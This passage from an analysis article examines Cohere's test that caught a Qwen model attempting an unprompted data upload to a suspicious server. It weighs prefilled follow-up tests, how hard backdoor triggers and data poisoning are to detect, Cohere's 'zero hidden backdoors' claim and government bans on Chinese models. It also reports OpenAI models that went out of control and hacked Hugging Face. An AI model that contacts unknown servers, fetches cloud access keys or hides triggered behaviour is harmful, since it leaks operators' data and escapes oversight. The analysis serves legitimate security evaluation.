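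Critics objected most strongly to Cohere's follow-up tests. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command, let it write the rest, and repeated this hundreds of times. This technique, called prefilling, shows what the model does after it has started such a command. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model used the address where cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a destination on its watchlist of suspicious servers rose from 0.5% to 23%.

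The critics are right that this step steered the model. A command to save a download needs an address, so almost any competent model would supply one. If both pairs of figures count completions, watchlist servers made up about one in eight of the addresses before the change (0.5 out of 4) and one in four afterwards (23 out of 92). Their share therefore only doubled, and most of the rise came from the model writing an address more often.

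The chance of an unprompted connection to a suspicious server is

P(starts a network command) × P(suspicious server, given that command)

Cohere's follow-up tests measured something like the second term. If the model started such a command unasked once in 50,000 calls, and a quarter of those commands went to a suspicious server, the bank would see one such connection in 200,000 calls. The prefilled figures help show what makes the behaviour more likely, but they would badly mislead a customer who took them for its frequency in normal use. Cohere says the original upload attempt happened without prefilling.

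When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released a record of the original run and a script for reproducing the follow-up tests. According to Cornelißen, the record stops before the result of the upload command. The script only makes the model continue a text that stops just before the address, so it cannot measure how often the model would try to connect on its own. The 64 addresses the model produced included Amazon and Microsoft servers and obvious placeholders, as well as Alibaba servers.

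One early sceptic who read the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was hiding its intent. This fits what Cohere observed better than either extreme. The model has a rare fault that could leak data from a badly secured system, and nobody has shown that Alibaba put it there.

Alibaba could say a lot about the cause, because it knows which systems it used in training. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the company was not immediately available for comment. Alibaba had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by the following day. In mid-November, *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) still described the cause as unknown.

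Cohere had a commercial interest in the result. It competes with Qwen for customers that want to run a model themselves, and it used the same post to promote its own models and call for government rules on where models come from. The test also came from Cohere Cyber, the new security business linked to its purchase of AISLE. None of this makes the records false, and publishing them exposed Cohere to criticism it could have avoided. But Cohere published no equivalent results for gpt-oss, Llama, DeepSeek or its own models, so a buyer cannot tell whether Qwen is unusual.

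Nick Frosst also went further than the evidence when he said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere had tested one Qwen model and documented one unprompted upload attempt. Cohere also lets customers run Qwen models on Model Vault, which is hard to reconcile with treating the whole family as untrustworthy. If the models are safe to use there because the service is well isolated, a bank can also use them safely on its own well-isolated machines.

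### Cohere's promise of "zero hidden backdoors"

Buyers should judge Command A+ by the standard Cohere applied to Qwen. In its press release, Cohere promised "zero hidden backdoors" and explained this as "full visibility into model architecture and behavior". People who download the weights can see the whole architecture, but they can see the model's behaviour only on the inputs they try.

| What a buyer might want to know | Can the buyer check it with the weights of Command A+? |
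|---|---|
| Do the files contain a hidden program as well as numbers? | Yes, by inspecting the files |
| Did somebody alter the files after Cohere published them? | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints |
| Does the model often behave dangerously on the buyer's tasks? | Yes, by testing it |
| Does it do so once in 100,000 calls? | Only with a very large test |
| Does it misbehave when it sees a secret trigger? | Not reliably |
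| Did the training data contain something harmful? | No, because Cohere has not released the data |

Knowing who published a model does not show what the model will do. A backdoor trigger is much harder to find than a rare fault, because repeating ordinary tasks may never set it off. A three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion possibilities, and the trigger could also be a date or a pattern in a spreadsheet. In a research post on backdoors, Origin concludes that nobody can reliably find a trigger by direct inspection or remove it by further training.

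Cohere knows far more about Command A+ than any customer does, but even Cohere cannot be certain that the model has no backdoors. Some of the training data came from outside companies, and some came from Common Crawl, which anyone can get text into by putting up a web page. Cohere can truthfully promise that it did not plant a backdoor and that it looked for one, but nobody can prove the stronger claim of "zero hidden backdoors" with current methods.

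Apache 2.0 does not change this, because it permits use of the weights without requiring Cohere to disclose how it made them. It probably makes some scrutiny easier, since a security firm can now test Command A+ for paying clients without wondering whether that counts as commercial use. But the firm examines the same weights it could have downloaded under the old kind of licence. Apache 2.0 also disclaims all warranties, so a bank that discovered a backdoor could not rely on the licence to recover its losses. The bank would need a paid contract in which Cohere repeats the promise and accepts liability.

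Cohere's plan to let auditors inspect the Model Vault software would not help either, because inspecting the software would not reveal a trigger inside the model.

The evidence on Chinese models needs the same caution. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), summarising an article in Rest of World, reports that no one had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* also found no solid evidence for US officials' fears of one. This is only mildly reassuring, since a well-made backdoor would be very hard to find. A lack of evidence therefore does not clear either Qwen or Command A+.

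A buyer may still reasonably trust Cohere more. A Canadian or European bank can sue Cohere in a familiar court, and Cohere would lose its government business if a backdoor were discovered. China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so buyers have reason to worry about what the Chinese government could ask of Alibaba. However, Origin found no public evidence that any state gives its developers a ready-made backdoor. No licence can provide these grounds for trust, which depend on the company and its government.

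### Government rules

A buyer can have good reason to avoid a Chinese model even if its engineers consider it safe. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order dates from 24 July, but the government did not publish the notice until 20 October. The order does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions.

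Johnson (2026) reports in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the department's reasons include the transfer of data to servers in China and the risk of malware. The concern about data transfers is convincing for DeepSeek's own app but weak for downloaded weights on an isolated machine. However, the order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems broad enough to include an American company's assistant built on DeepSeek's weights. An agency that ran a DeepSeek model on Cohere's Model Vault would probably be breaking the order too.

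Australia and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek on government systems in early 2025. Rules that name a company or an app can leave it unclear whether staff may use the downloaded weights. Cohere has asked governments to say whether their restrictions cover models on government computers. Zhang said he wanted companies to treat open-weight models like any other program from the internet, but was not asking for full regulation.

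The US order does not name Alibaba, but a cautious company might worry that a later one will. A White House memo alleged that Alibaba gives technical support to Chinese military operations, according to a *Financial Times* report described in Taipei Times (2025). Alibaba called the claims completely false. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts to distil Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That accusation concerns how Alibaba may have trained its models and is not evidence that they leak customers' data, but it gives American politicians another reason to restrict them.

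A bank can estimate the cost of a possible ban. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a new rule will force it to replace Qwen, a free Chinese model, and that replacing it would cost $2 million. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, so the bank would pay up to that much more each year for a Cohere model. A supplier to the US government might put the chance much higher, while a Brazilian retailer might put it close to zero. An American bank would not face this cost with Google's Gemma, so the fear of a ban on Chinese models does little to help Cohere against American rivals.

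Restrictions also raise the question of what counts as a Chinese model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* reports that 27 of the 46 models in one catalogue of Nvidia's Nemotron family are documented as derived from Qwen's weights. Nvidia built others from its own weights or from Llama. A bank that bans Chinese models must therefore check which weights each American model was built from, and decide whether Nvidia's further training makes a Qwen-based model acceptable.

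There are alternatives to bans. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that developers can train censorship out of a Chinese model and label products built on it. Semafor's report supports his point about censorship. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales suggested that countries classify models by appropriate use, as they do with films. Neither proposal would reveal a secret trigger, but a rule that admits every Canadian model wouldn't either.

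### Risks from American suppliers

Cohere also wants buyers to be wary of American models. The US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models justifies that caution for hosted services, but a German bank with its own copy of gpt-oss can keep running it whatever the US government does. The supplier's country matters more for future versions and technical support.

American models can be dangerous too, and a buyer who relied on nationality alone would have distrusted the wrong model in July 2026. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that two OpenAI models went out of control that month and hacked into Hugging Face, and that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence. The hack did real damage, whereas Qwen's upload attempt took place in a test and Cohere blocked it.

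Chinese companies have similar worries about American products. Hale (2026), in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, reports that Alibaba acted after Anthropic's programming tool turned out to be tracking whether people used it from China. If large Chinese and American companies avoid each other's tools, a supplier from a third country may gain customers. Alibaba itself is an unlikely customer for Cohere, though, because it has its own models.

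### Whether buyers act on origin

Many developers use Chinese models. In the year before March 2026, these models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a larger share than any other country's. Cohere cites this figure from Hugging Face's spring report and adds that Chinese models handled more than 30% of requests on OpenRouter. Hugging Face also counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen.

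These numbers are weak evidence about the banks and governments that Cohere wants as customers. Lambert's account supports the opposite conclusion, but it is anecdotal. In a good procurement survey, companies would report whether they had rejected a model because of its origin, whether they would have paid more for an alternative, and whether they made an exception for isolated machines.

Agencies have to follow the DeepSeek order, so it is stronger evidence than any stated preference or the enquiries that BetaKit reported Cohere received after the ban on Anthropic's models. However, it shows only what one government requires of its own offices, which can use several American models instead.

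Cohere can grow even if most developers don't care where a model comes from. It reports only 300 customers, so another 300 large organisations willing to pay for a supplier outside China and the United States would double its customer base. But a German ministry that rules out both countries could still choose Mistral Large 3 instead of Command A+. Mistral's model has the same Apache 2.0 licence and comes from inside the European Union.
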